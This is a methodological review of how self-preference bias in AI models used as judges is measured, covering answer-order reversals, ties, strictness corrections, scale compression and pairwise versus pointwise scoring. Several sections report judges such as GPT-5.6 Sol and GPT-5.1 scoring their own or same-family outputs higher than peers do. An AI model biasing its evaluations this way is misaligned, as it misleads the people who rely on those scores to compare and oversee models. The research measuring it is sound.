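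When a judge changes its preference after the answers are swapped, researchers often record a tie. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) did this with GPT-5.1 as the judge, counting a win only if it preferred the same answer in both orders. *WARP* (2026) used the same rule, and 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons ended as ties. These ties differ from ties the judge declares in both orders, because the judge has expressed two opposite preferences rather than found the answers equal.

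The difference matters for measures that treat a tie as false credit, as the HSPP ratio does. Suppose J's answer should lose, but J picks it in one order and R's answer in the other, so the researcher records a tie. J's answer then receives false credit for the whole pair, although J was right in one of the two orders.

Suppose J judges 100 of its own losing answers. It picks its own answer in both orders 5 times, picks the better answer in both orders 15 times and reverses its choice between orders 80 times. On 100 losing answers from other models, the corresponding counts are 3, 17 and 80. The ratio between J's false-credit rates depends heavily on how the reversals are counted.

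| Treatment of reversals | False credit for J's answers | False credit for other models' answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, counted as false credit | 85% | 83% | 1.02 |
| Half a win | 45% | 43% | 1.05 |
| Discarded | 25% | 15% | 1.67 |

J looks almost fair in the first two rows and strongly biased in the last. The last row uses only 20 pairs of each kind, so a few verdicts could change it considerably. Reporting all three counts shows readers how much the result depends on the rule.

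The rule for combining verdicts from the two orders can also affect a comparison between pairwise and pointwise scoring. *FormalRewardBench* credits a pairwise judge only if it picks the correct proof in both orders, so a reversal counts as a failure. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second, and its pairwise score was only 9.4%. Its pointwise score was higher, at 13.7%, but this doesn't show that it judged proofs better one at a time, because the pairwise rule required two correct verdicts.

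### Separating order from chance

A verdict can also change when the researcher repeats the same comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied this with two OpenAI models as judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 questions, each judge compared two answers 50 times, in random order and with ties allowed. It also scored each answer separately 50 times from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini had written one answer in each pair and GPT-4o the other.

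On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. The median rates were 4% and 6%, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions, and the highest rate was 56%. With the temperature set to zero, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The answer order varied between runs, so some verdicts may have changed because of position rather than chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* kept the order fixed and found average rates of 2.9% to 7.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5.

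Some reversals after a swap would therefore have happened without it. Researchers can estimate how many by rerunning each comparison in the same order. Awuni and colleagues offer a rougher test that needs no reruns. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, it will reverse its choice on 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is at most 50%, so Gemma's rate of 78.8% can't come from chance alone. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer about 88% of the time would produce that rate. Qwen's 42.1% could come from chance, position bias or both.

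Yagubyan also found that judges often picked a consistent winner when they gave the two answers nearly equal scores. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one model's answers significantly higher overall. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise comparison can produce an apparent winner even when a judge has little or no preference.

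The data also fit preferences that were real but small. The answers' average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for higher scores. The significance test combined all 29 questions, so opposite preferences on different questions could cancel out. With 50 scores per answer and typical noise of 0.6 points, a gap of 0.36 on a single question is about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The judges also did not have to pick a winner, because they could declare ties.

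The same experiment shows how easily position bias and self-preference are confused. Yagubyan reports a first-position bias for GPT-4o-mini because answer A won most of the verdicts on 21 of the 29 questions. But GPT-4o-mini had written answer A in every pair, and Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result. The paper also does not make clear whether "A" still refers to the author or to the position once the order varies. GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote neither answer, favoured A on 17 questions, and a difference of four questions is too small to show whether self-preference contributed.

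### How often recent judges reverse

Norman and colleagues provide the broadest recent figures, from tests of 16 judges at temperature zero in March and April 2026. The median judge reversed on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, and on 17% from JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found reversal rates of 25% for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2 on news summaries, but the different material makes it hard to tell how much judges have improved.

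Difficulty affects some judges much more than others. Llama 3.3 70B reversed on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of the harder JudgeBench pairs, and GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed less often on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it, so these models may behave differently in ordinary use.

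A judge can give consistent verdicts across reruns and still have position bias. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but it also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges whose bias Norman and colleagues measured, favouring one position in about 69% of its verdicts.

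At the median reversal rate for MT-Bench, the choice of how to count reversals makes little difference. Suppose J's answer wins 55 of 100 pairs in both orders, R's wins 36 in both orders, and the verdict reverses with the order in the other 9. J's win rate is 59.5% if reversals count as half a win and 60.4% if they are excluded. If instead 55 pairs reverse, close to the rate in Awuni and colleagues' panel, and J wins 27 of the other 45, the two figures are 54.5% and 60%. Tests of self-preference are likely to fall between these cases or nearer the second, because they work best with closely matched answers, on which judges reverse most readily.

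## Measuring self-preference in pointwise scoring when judges use the scale differently

Pointwise scoring avoids the problem of answer order, but its results depend on how each judge uses the scale. Suppose a judge, J, gives its own answers an average of 7 out of 10 and other models' answers a 6, while several other judges give both groups an 8. J is two points stricter than the other judges on other models' answers, but only one point stricter on its own. After we subtract J's general strictness of two points, J favours itself by one point, even though it scores its own answers lower than the other judges do.

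### Correcting for strictness

The correction is a difference-in-differences, which subtracts one gap from another:

Self-preference = (J's average score for its own answers − J's average score for others' answers) − (peers' average score for J's answers − peers' average score for others' answers)

In the example, this is (7 − 6) − (8 − 8) = 1. J's strictness lowers both of its averages by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. Subtracting the peers' gap removes any real difference in quality. If the peers had given J's answers a 9 and the others an 8, J's one-point gap would have matched theirs, and its self-preference would have been zero.

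The formula assumes that J is equally strict with good and bad answers, and that the peers don't favour any model. It also assumes that the peers' scores reflect quality correctly. A judge that gives more weight to accuracy than its peers do will seem to favour accurate models, including itself if its own answers are among the most accurate.

### A strict judge that went easier on itself

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out 178 requests that users had sent to K-Dense Web, an online research assistant for scientists. Three judges scored each of the 1,602 runs from 0 to 10. They judged one run at a time, with the models' names removed, and opened the files the run had produced. The judges were two of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5, and one outside model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

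The judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order, but some gave higher scores than others. Sol gave an average score of 5.37, Grok 6.24 and Qwen 6.38. For each judge that was also a contestant, the table shows the four averages used in the formula.

| Average score | Sol as judge | Grok as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score for its own runs | 7.90 | 7.26 |
| Judge's score for other models' runs | 5.06 | 6.11 |
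| Peers' score for the judge's runs | 8.10 | 6.80 |
| Peers' score for other models' runs | 6.09 | 5.76 |
| Self-preference | +0.83 | +0.11 |

Without a correction for how generously each judge scores in general, Grok appears to favor its own runs and Sol does not. Grok scored its own runs 0.46 points higher than its peers did, while Sol scored its own 0.20 points lower. But Grok also scored everyone else's runs 0.35 points higher than its peers did, and Sol scored them 1.03 points lower. Subtracting these general differences leaves a self-preference of about 0.11 points for Grok and 0.83 points for Sol.

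Grok's result depends on which peer it is compared with. Calculated from the judges' separate averages, its self-preference is +0.28 points against Sol and −0.06 against Qwen. Qwen is the better comparison because it had no runs of its own to favour, and against Qwen, Grok shows no self-preference. Sol's self-preference hardly changes, at +0.80 against Qwen and +0.85 against Grok. Each model ran each task, and each judge scored each run, only once, so these figures include some chance variation that the study could not measure.

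The scores Sol gave as a judge decided first place. Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 0.42 points in the combined results, but the other two judges, Grok and Qwen, both put Opus slightly ahead. Sol gave Opus an average of 6.40, while Grok gave it 8.15 and Qwen gave it 8.29. Strictness also affected the yes-or-no verdicts on whether a run fully satisfied the request. A majority of judges passed 75% of Opus's runs and 71% of Sol's, but all three passed only 23% of Opus's and 56% of Sol's, because a unanimous pass required Sol's vote.

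Sol was also more lenient toward GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model. It scored Luna 0.43 points below the other judges' average, but scored four of the other models 1.21 to 1.82 points below. Including Luna among the "others" therefore lowers the estimate of Sol's self-preference, which rises from 0.83 to about 0.91 when we leave Luna out.

Sol may also have different standards. The judges tagged a run as overclaiming if the answer overstated what the model had done. They applied this tag in 6.4% of assessments of Sol's runs, 9.7% of Luna's, and at least 27% of every other model's. If Sol penalises overclaiming more heavily than Grok and Qwen do, it would mark down every model outside its family without favouring its own. However, Sol made a third of these assessments, so the tags are not independent evidence. Brueckner and colleagues could not tell whether Sol's relatively high scores for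 Luna came from a real disagreement about quality or from recognising its family's work.

### Choosing neutral models for comparison

In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner comparison group. They tested 28 models as companions in 20-turn conversations with simulated users based on 500 personas in Chinese and 500 in English. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on up to ten skills, such as recognising emotions and gently challenging a user.

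To measure GPT-5.1's bias, Liu and colleagues subtracted the other judges' average score from GPT-5.1's score for each conversation. They then averaged these differences separately for OpenAI's models and for 17 neutral models, which came from developers with no judge on the panel. Including models from the DeepSeek or Opus families in the neutral group could distort the comparison, because those judges might also favour their own families.

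In Chinese, GPT-5.1 scored OpenAI's models 0.016 points above the other judges and the neutral models 0.263 points below them, a difference of 0.279. Judged only on its scores for OpenAI's models, GPT-5.1 would have looked almost impartial. In English, the figures were 0.147 above and 0.062 below, a difference of 0.209.

These numbers mix self-preference with family preference, because four of the five OpenAI models were not GPT-5.1. When Liu and colleagues excluded GPT-5.1's own conversations, the difference fell to 0.263 points in Chinese and 0.169 in English. If the five models carried equal weight, GPT-5.1 favoured its own conversations by about 0.34 points in Chinese and 0.37 in English. It would then have favoured itself more than the other OpenAI models, but most of its preference extended to the whole family.

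Dropping a judge's scores for its own family is an obvious remedy, but it creates a new problem if the judges differ in strictness, as the English scores for two models show.

| Model | DeepSeek's score | Opus 4.8's score | GPT-5.1's score | Average without its family's judge | The same average after correcting for strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.54 | 8.15 | 8.32 | 8.43 | 8.20 |
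| GPT-5.5 | 8.57 | 8.03 | 8.50 | 8.30 | 8.29 |

Opus was the strictest judge. Without its score for itself, Opus's average came only from the two less strict judges, while GPT-5.5's average still included Opus's low score. This put Opus first, but GPT-5.5 moved ahead once Liu and colleagues subtracted each judge's strictness.

For the final ranking, Liu and colleagues kept every judge and fitted a model in which each score is the sum of the contestant's quality, the judge's leniency and random error. In English, the estimated leniency ranged from −0.47 points for Opus to +0.48 for DeepSeek. But the model gives each judge a single leniency for all contestants, so it cannot represent a judge that is more generous to its own family. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore dilutes self-preference without eliminating it.

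### When the correction leaves nothing

The correction can also remove nearly all of the apparent self-preference, as it did in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, where the judges scored a model's choice of story elements, not prose it had written. In K-Bench the judges read the models' final answers, and in CompanionBench they read whole conversations, so they could favour a model's style. We would expect so little self-preference in the story experiment if judges mainly favour their own wording, but the tasks and models also differed in other ways. An average near zero can also result when some judges score their own outputs too high and others score theirs too low.

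### When strictness changes along the scale

A judge may be strict with good answers and lenient with bad ones, which squeezes its scores into a narrower range. Suppose J has no favourites but always halves the score its peers would give and adds 4. If the peers give J's answers an 8 and the others a 6, J gives them 8 and 7. The formula yields (8 − 7) − (8 − 6) = −1, so J seems biased against itself. If the peers give J's answers a 4 and the others a 6, J gives them 6 and 7, and the formula yields (6 − 7) − (4 − 6) = +1. Scale compression can therefore make strong models look biased against themselves and weak models look self-preferring.

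Researchers can correct for this by standardising the scores, which means subtracting each judge's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores spread. In this example, J's standard deviation is half its peers', so the standardised gaps match and J's self-preference is zero. This works only if all the judges score the same answers and J compresses the whole scale evenly.

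Sol seems to compress the scale in K-Bench. Its average scores for Claude Opus 5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, the strongest and weakest models outside its family, were 3.98 points apart, while its peers' were 5.25 points apart. Brueckner and colleagues say the markdowns are smaller for weak models because a judge can't take much off a score that is already close to zero.

Whatever the cause, comparing a strong model with weak ones understates Sol's bias. We can instead compare Sol with only the four models outside its family that its peers scored above 6 on average. Sol marked these down by 1.53 points on average but itself by only 0.21, which gives a self-preference of about 1.3 points. The same calculation for Luna gives 1.10, the figure Brueckner and colleagues report after matching for score range. The estimate of 1.3 rests on only four rivals, but it suggests the published 0.83 is conservative.

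The top of the scale can also hide bias. If J would give its own answer 9.5 without bias and 10.5 with it, the limit of 10 hides half of the bias. The practical ceiling may be lower than 10. In K-Bench, only 1.8% of the judges' nearly 40,000 scores were 10s, while about half were 8s or 9s. The instructions contributed to this by reserving 9 and 10 for expert work fit to publish. A lenient judge that already gives most answers a 9 has little room to score its own answers higher, while a strict judge has plenty.

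A judge's scores can also depend on the range available, which is known as score-range bias. A judge might give most decent answers an 8 when the maximum is 10 but a 3 when the maximum is 5. Doubling the 3 gives 6, not 8, so researchers can't combine results from the two scales by multiplying. If the bias pulls the scores for J's answers and its rivals' answers towards the same number, it also shrinks the gap between them. The formula can't recover that gap when J gives both answers the same score.

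### How much information ties conceal

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) examined how a judge's tied scores can hide differences in quality when it has to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt (best-of-N selection). GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. It gave two answers of similar quality the same score 66.5% of the time, while the reference scores for the same pairs tied only 16.1% of the time.

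Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs in both formats. It scored the two answers separately, and also compared them directly, with ties allowed.

| Result on the same 7,000 pairs | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when the judge preferred one answer | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement when a tie counts as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
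| Share of the possible improvement over a random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference preferred one. When it compared the answers directly, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. It could therefore tell many of these answers apart, even though it had scored them equally.

These results probably overstate what direct comparison would achieve in practice. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which made the choice easy. The reference scores also only approximate quality. When judges had to choose the best of four answers with token use taken into account, pairwise comparison did worse than pointwise scoring for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.

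Llama models had written all the answers, so GPT-5 could not favour its own. But ties would hide self-preference just as they hide differences in quality. Suppose J and R write 100 pairs of equally good answers, and J prefers its own in 60% of the pairs it doesn't tie. If J ties 60 pairs when it scores answers separately, its own answers win 24 and lose 16, which is a win rate of 54% with ties counted as half a win. If J ties only 4 pairs when it compares answers directly, the win rate is almost 60%. J is equally biased in both cases, but separate scoring makes the bias look less than half as large.

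Rescaling scores without changing their order can't break ties. Landesberg rescaled the scores of five judges in this way to match the reference more closely. This improved their overall correlation with the reference by about 23%, but the judges were no better at choosing between answers to the same prompt. Adding answer length to the adjustment did break ties, but often in favour of the wrong answer.

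Coarse scoring distorts average scores less than it distorts counts of wins. Suppose judge J estimates its own answers 0.2 points too high and rounds every estimate to a whole number. If the estimates are spread evenly along the scale, the extra 0.2 raises the scores of one in five of its own answers by a point, so the average gap is still 0.2. Averaging over many varied answers can therefore reveal a bias that doesn't appear in most individual pairs. But if all the estimates lie between 7.6 and 8.2, J gives every answer an 8 and the gap disappears.

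A researcher can also recover the gap by using the mean of the judge's score distribution instead of its most likely score, as Panickssery and colleagues do. In the earlier example, the most likely score was 4 for both answers, but the means were 4.2 and 3.8, a difference of 0.4. The mean doesn't help if J assigns almost all the probability to the top score for both answers. If the provider doesn't disclose the probabilities, a researcher can approximate the mean by averaging repeated scores for each answer, sampled from J with some randomness.

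### Scores and rankings from the same medical judgments

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues shows how much the conclusion can depend on whether researchers use scores or ranks. Its eight judges, two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, scored accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. In the same response, each judge also gave a ranking without ties, which did not have to follow its scores.

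Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same answer:

Rank bias = other judges' average rank for the answer − its own model's rank for it

Score bias = its own model's score for the answer − other judges' average score for it

A positive number means that the judge was more generous to its own answer than the others were. The table also shows the largest rank bias each judge could have had, which is the bias it would show if it always put its own answer first. This maximum follows from the published ranks and win rates.

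| Judge | Rank bias, in places | Largest possible rank bias | Score bias, in points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 3.7 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 2.7 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | 3.1 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 1.0 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | 5.6 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | 3.7 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | 3.5 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 6.0 | 0.00 |

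All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). An answer can move at most seven places in a list of eight. The pattern appears much less consistent in the raw scores. Terra had the lowest score bias but the second-highest rank bias, and Qwen 3.8 27B had no score bias.

Strictness does not affect ranks, because every judge has to use each place from first to eighth exactly once, but score bias includes all of a judge's strictness. So to find out whether Terra favoured itself in its scores, we would also need to know how harshly it scored everyone else.

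We can still correct for strictness across the group by averaging the eight judges' score biases. A judge's strictness lowers its own score bias but raises that of the other seven, because it lowers the average they are compared with, and these effects cancel out in the mean. The mean score bias is +0.17 points, so the judges as a group favoured their own answers in their scores as well as their ranks.

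This score bias seems to be smaller than the rank bias. The best and worst models were 1.34 points apart in average score and 5.1 places apart in average rank, so one place corresponds to about 0.26 points. By this rough conversion, the score bias of 0.17 points is about two-thirds of a place, or roughly half the rank bias. Part of the difference may come from answers with equal scores, which a judge still has to rank. The conversion also assumes that one place corresponds to the same number of points across the whole scale, although the best answers were already close to full marks.

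Ansari and colleagues also standardised the scores, but they report the result only for a second experiment, in which the same eight models each played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations with a Mistral model as the patient. The judges scored and ranked the consultations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average rank bias towards the judges' own work was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and the bias in the standardised scores was between 0.25 and 0.30.

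The raw scores were less stable than the rank bias. After two turns, Terra scored its own consultations 0.36 points lower than the other judges did, but after eight turns it scored them 0.08 points higher. Its rank bias stayed between 0.72 and 0.90 places throughout. Raw scores alone could have led a researcher to conclude that Terra was biased against itself if the conversation stopped after two turns, or slightly in its own favour if it stopped after eight.

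Rank bias also has a ceiling. Opus came fourth on the 620 questions with a bias of 0.97 places, which was close to the highest it could have had, because the other judges already placed its answers second on average and it nearly always placed them first. Qwen 3.5 122B had a bias of 0.73 places out of a possible 5.6. The order of the judges in the table therefore doesn't show which had the strongest underlying preference.

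Rankings also let one judge's bias affect the measured bias of another. A judge that moves its own answer up by one place pushes the other seven down by an average of a seventh of a place each. Each model's answer therefore ranks lower with the other judges partly because they are promoting their own. By that ratio, about 1.07 of the 1.22 places would come from judges promoting their own answers and 0.15 from their rivals doing the same.

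Family preference can make measured self-preference too low, because each judge's comparison group includes another model from its own family, which may also favour the judge's answer. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. But one of those two answers was the judge's own, so this figure doesn't show how much judges favour the other model in their family.

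Several checks left the main result almost unchanged. Ansari and colleagues estimated how much each list position raised or lowered an answer's rank, relative to the judge's usual ranking of the model that wrote it. After they subtracted these effects, the average rank bias was 1.22 places. When judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without being given the five criteria, the bias was 1.26 places. Showing the models' names on 200 questions reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

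Longer answers tended to rank higher, by 1.31 places for each doubling in length, but length doesn't consistently explain self-preference. When their own answer was longer than usual, judges showed less self-preference, but in the simulated consultations they showed more.

The judges saw all eight answers together, so their scores are not evidence about isolated pointwise scoring. They also gave scores and ranks in the same response, which may have made the two more alike than in separate tests. Each model wrote only one answer per question, and each judge evaluated it once in each condition. The physicians' review was unfinished, so the study can't show which rankings were medically correct.

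## What happened when the same answers were judged in both formats

Isolating the effect of format requires the same judges to assess the same answers in pairs and one at a time, with nothing else changed. Two studies come close. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) had three models judge news summaries both ways, and Pombal and colleagues (2026) compared the formats using nine open-weight judges and instructions that a program can check. In both studies, self-preference looked stronger in pairwise comparison. Neither shows how much stronger, because the first used two measures with different ranges and the second did not publish its pairwise figures.

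### Three models judging news summaries

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 each summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets. For XSUM they wrote one sentence of at most 30 words, and for CNN/DailyMail three or four short highlights. Each model then judged its own summaries against those of the other two models and the human-written summaries included in the datasets.

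In pairwise comparison, the model read the article and two summaries, then answered "1" or "2" to choose between them. It did this twice, once with the summaries in each order. In pointwise scoring, it read the article and one summary and gave a number from 1 to 5. Both scores use the model's probabilities for each possible reply.

The table shows how strongly each judge favoured its own summaries. In the first two columns of figures, 0.5 means no preference. The rating score is the average of the published results against the two other models and the human writers.

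| Judge and dataset | Pairwise score | Rating score | Choice reversed with the order | Own summary picked in both orders | Other summary picked in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.705 | 0.547 | 22.8% | 59.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4, CNN | 0.912 | 0.524 | 8.8% | 87.7% | 3.4% |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.582 | 0.509 | 57.8% | 30.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CNN | 0.431 | 0.503 | 51.7% | 15.1% | 33.2% |
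| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.511 | 0.500 | 75.5% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| Llama 2, CNN | 0.505 | 0.501 | 100% | 0% | 0.1% |

GPT-4 favoured its own summaries in both formats, on both XSUM and CNN. In pairwise comparison, GPT-3.5 favoured its own summaries on XSUM but the other summaries on CNN. Its average pointwise ratings were almost neutral on both datasets. It rated GPT-4's summaries slightly above its own and the human-written ones slightly below.

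Llama 2 is little help in comparing the formats, because it hardly distinguished between summaries in either. All its rating scores were between 0.499 and 0.502, even against the human writers. In pairwise comparison, it reversed its choice on three-quarters of the XSUM pairs and nearly all of the CNN pairs when the summaries swapped positions. Its pairwise scores near 0.5 therefore mostly reflect position bias and do not show that it was impartial.

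The study's overall reversal rates of 25%, 58% and 89% also include a task in which the models had to identify their own summary. When the models were asked which summary they preferred, the rates averaged 16% for GPT-4, 55% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Llama 2. How these reversals are treated makes a large difference for GPT-3.5. Its pairwise score was only 0.582, but it chose its own XSUM summaries in 72% of the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders.

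### Why the two scores differ in more than size

The rating score is the judge's rating for its own summary divided by the sum of the two ratings, so a large gap between the ratings can still give a score close to 0.5. GPT-4's score against the human XSUM summaries was 0.596, which means it rated them about a third lower than its own, for example 3.0 against 4.4. That is a large gap on a five-point scale. GPT-3.5's pairwise score on the same dataset was similar, at 0.582, but in pairwise comparison that is a modest preference.

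Small rating gaps are also hard to convert into pairwise choices without knowing how noisy the ratings are. GPT-4's rating score against GPT-3.5 on XSUM was 0.510, which would fit average ratings of 4.40 and 4.23. With those averages, GPT-4's summary would get the higher rating about 60% of the time if the noise in each rating had a standard deviation of 0.5, but about 89% of the time if it were 0.1. The published averages do not show which noise level is closer to the actual one.

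GPT-4's pairwise preference for itself was much stronger on CNN than on XSUM, but its rating score was higher on XSUM. Stretching the rating score by a fixed amount would therefore not make the two formats agree. The higher rating score on XSUM comes mostly from the low ratings for the human summaries there. Against the other two models alone, GPT-4's rating scores averaged 0.522 on XSUM and 0.518 on CNN.

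In the same study, Panickssery and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on 500 XSUM articles to pick out its own summaries from pairs. Its pairwise self-preference on XSUM then rose to 0.898, about the same as GPT-4's 0.912 on CNN. But its average rating score rose to 0.620, compared with 0.524 for GPT-4. Similar pairwise preferences can therefore occur with very different rating gaps, at least across different judges and datasets.

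We can still compare the direction of the ratings with that of the choices by checking whether two judges' scores for themselves add up to more than 1. Panickssery and colleagues report that the sum was above 1 for every pair of models in pairwise comparison. The sums from the ratings in their appendix are also above 1, but barely. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 add up to 1.006 on XSUM and 1.008 on CNN, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 add up to 1.003 on both, which is close to rounding error.

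The largest total, 1.033 for GPT-4 and Llama 2 on XSUM, is weak evidence of self-preference. Llama rated everything alike, so its score for itself would be about 0.5 whichever summary was better. If GPT-4's summaries were better and GPT-4 rated them higher for that reason, the two scores would add up to more than 1 without any bias. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 make a better test, because both rated GPT-4's summaries higher. GPT-4 gave itself about twice the advantage that GPT-3.5 gave it, but a wider spread in GPT-4's ratings could also explain this.

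People did not check which summaries were better. Both formats used the same summaries, so a difference between formats can't come from a change in their quality. However, pairwise comparison might strengthen a justified preference as well as an unjustified one. GPT-4's score of 0.912 on CNN may mean that its summaries were better, that it was biased towards them, or both.

The two prompts also differed in wording. The pairwise prompt asked which summary the model preferred, while the pointwise prompt told the model it was an expert in news summaries and asked for a score. The comparison therefore can't separate any effect of wording from the effect of format. The judges are now mainly of historical interest, especially Llama 2, whose reversal rate would rule it out as a pairwise judge today.

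### Nine judges and one measure

Pombal and colleagues avoided the problem of two scales by calculating the HSPP ratio in every format. They tested judges on the 541 prompts in IFEval, which contain 834 instructions. They used the checking program's verdicts as the reference judgment, so a judge could not get a high ratio just by writing better answers.

The judges worked in four formats. Two were forms of rubric scoring, in which they marked an answer on one criterion at a time or on all its criteria together. In direct scoring, they read one answer and reported how many of the criteria it met, such as "2/3". In pairwise comparison, they said which of two answers met the criteria better or declared a tie. The judges had the same criteria in every format, so no format required more guessing than another about what counted as a good answer.

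The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders. If it picked a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other, Pombal and colleagues kept the winner. If it picked different winners, they recorded a tie.

The paper reports "significantly more severe" self-preference in pairwise comparison than in direct or rubric scoring, which showed similar levels. Judging one criterion at a time also produced slightly more self-preference than judging all criteria together. The paper plots the ratios for pairwise comparison and direct scoring on a chart without printing their values or confidence intervals, so the size of the difference is less clear than its direction.

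Pombal and colleagues compared whole answers and found that, with rubric scoring one criterion at a time, the nine judges in the format comparison had self-preference ratios between 1.01 and 1.20, with an average of 1.08. Only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick had 95% confidence intervals clearly above 1. Pairwise comparison therefore did worse than a format in which most of these judges showed little measurable self-preference.

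### How much of the difference could come from the measure

That low starting point may be partly due to the ratio's upper limit. When marking one criterion at a time, eight of the nine judges wrongly passed between 62% and 96% of the criteria that unrelated models' answers had failed, so their ratios could not exceed 1.62. For Gemma 3 4B, the limit was 1.04 and the ratio was 1.03.

The comparison with pairwise judging used whole answers, but a high rate of false credit limits that ratio in the same way. If seeing two answers side by side makes failures easier to spot, other models will get less false credit, and the ratio can rise further. The ratio could then be higher in pairwise comparison even if the judge's underlying bias were the same. To check this, we would need the separate rates of false credit in each format, but the paper gives them only for rubric scoring.

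Ties are another problem, because J is likely to make different mistakes in each format. Suppose a prompt has one criterion, "no commas", and J's answer contains a comma while R's does not. If J marks the answers separately and overlooks its own comma, both answers pass and tie. J's answer can win only if J also wrongly fails R's. In pairwise comparison, J's answer can win through a single wrong verdict. IFEval has only about 1.5 criteria per prompt, so this situation is common.

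The HSPP ratio counts undeserved ties and undeserved wins equally. Pombal and colleagues also report the share of each judge's false credit that came from wins, so we can estimate a ratio for wins alone. For Qwen 3 235B under rubric scoring, wins made up 8.1% of the false credit it gave its own answers and 5.0% of the false credit it gave others' answers. Multiplying its whole-answer ratio of 1.17 by 8.1/5.0 gives about 1.9. The same calculation lowers Llama 4 Maverick's ratio from 1.20 to about 0.8.

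Across the nine judges, the average rises from 1.08 to about 1.3. These estimates are rough because undeserved wins were rare, but they show that rubric scoring can look considerably more biased when ties don't count. If pairwise comparison produced fewer ties, this could explain some of the difference between the formats.

Recording reversals as ties probably has the opposite effect, because it pulls the ratio towards 1. Pombal and colleagues still found a higher ratio in pairwise comparison, so their result is harder to dismiss as a product of the scoring rules.

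### What the nine judges can't tell us

The result for direct scoring provides little evidence about the familiar kind of pointwise scoring, in which a judge rates overall quality from 1 to 10. A judge that reports "2/3" is counting the criteria an answer meets, which is close to rubric scoring, so the similar levels of self-preference in the two methods are unsurprising. A rating of overall quality would give a judge more room to reward its own style, but would also bring back the problems of strictness and unused parts of the scale.

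IFEval also leaves out much of what people ask judges to assess. Checking an answer for commas requires no taste, and a judge told to do this has less reason to consider tone or structure. The choice of pairwise or pointwise format might matter more, or less, for open-ended answers.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether four models resisted corrections to their own writing. Each model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, then accepted or rejected an edit that the IFEval program had confirmed would fix it. The models showed little or no self-preference. This does not contradict the results of Pombal and colleagues, because accepting an edit is a different task from scoring an answer or choosing between two. But it suggests that findings from one evaluation task may not carry over to another, even with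 the same benchmark.

To save money, Pombal and colleagues ran GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only on rubric scoring with one criterion at a time, so the format comparison includes no closed models. This gap is important because GPT-5 had the highest whole-answer ratio of the twelve judges, at 1.66.

The effect of reasoning is also unsettled. In pairwise comparison, Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges gave fewer undeserved votes to their own answers when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning first. Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit in rubric scoring. More reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but its ratio on single criteria rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. The confidence intervals overlap, and the ratio can rise because a judge makes fewer mistakes about other models, even if it gives itself no more false credit. Reasoning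 may also work differently in the two formats, but the studies used different judges and measures, so their results can't settle this.

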